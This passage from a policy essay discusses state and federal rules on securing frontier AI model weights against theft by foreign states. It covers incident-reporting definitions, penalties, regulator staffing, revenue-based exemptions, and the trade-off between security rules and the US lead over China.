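New York and California would not necessarily learn that a foreign state had stolen a model's weights. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and California's definition is the same. A developer that knew a foreign intelligence service had copied its model and used it for espionage might therefore not have to report the theft to either state.

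The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can now seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, both a tenth of the original limits, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Fines like these would hardly influence the developer in the worked example, which saves hundreds of millions of dollars a year by underinvesting.

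New York makes developers pay for their own supervision by dividing the cost of a new state office among them. The office, which can write further rules, opened its register of large developers in November 2026. That month the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The Trump administration wants Congress to override these state requirements with a federal law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington research organisation. In June 2026 the administration set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. None of these measures requires a developer to withstand attacks by foreign states.

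### What regulators do not know

Governments can fail too, because officials see less of a developer's systems than its engineers do, and a rule may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. Arnold replies that transparency cannot protect a developer from espionage.

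Regulators are also short of people. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's security chapter praised the AI Office's staff but warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, less than four months before its law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

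Governments can attract better technical staff if they change how they recruit. The EU experts point to Britain's AI Security Institute, which attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying far more than government technical jobs usually do and hiring much faster. Regulators also need to know less about a developer's systems if they set security goals and use staged attacks to test whether the developer meets them. Intelligence agencies can supply knowledge of the attackers, so the government's disadvantage is smaller here than in most industries.

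### Whether rules would entrench the leaders

Lawmakers have tried to keep the fixed costs of security rules from shutting out smaller companies. California and New York require security frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the EU's code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports.

Exemptions based on size protect competition but can leave dangerous models poorly secured. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a dangerous model with investors' money and still fall below the revenue threshold. Basing the threshold on a model's capabilities would close this gap, and public money for shared security tools could then help small firms meet the rule. Helping small firms that cannot afford protection would be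 easier to justify to taxpayers than subsidising large firms that can pay for their own.

### Whether security rules could cost America its lead

Arnold rejects the view that America should let its companies innovate quickly while export controls slow China. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, told Congress at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that a patchwork of state AI rules would be "tantamount to shooting ourselves in the foot" in the race with China. He was objecting to conflicting state laws, which a single federal security standard could replace, though even that would slow developers somewhat.

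Suppose new security rules slowed every American developer by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead. To preserve the lead, the rules would have to lower the yearly risk of theft by at least 15 percentage points. Raising security to the social optimum in the worked example lowers the risk by only three points, so the rules would reduce the lead by more than they protected. If the weakest developer had a 50% risk and the rules cut it to 5%, the rules would protect an expected 3.6 months of the lead.

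The objection is therefore serious if developers are already fairly secure, but weak if a foreign state could probably take their models now. The reported SL3 ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic make the second case more plausible. Competitors that copy American models would also slow down if American progress slowed, so the United States may lose less than 1.2 months of its lead.

The length of the lead also matters less for some dangers than for others. A stolen model that helped someone attack hospitals would do the same damage whether its developer was eight months or two months ahead of China, so preventing that harm could justify some delay even if it shortened the lead.
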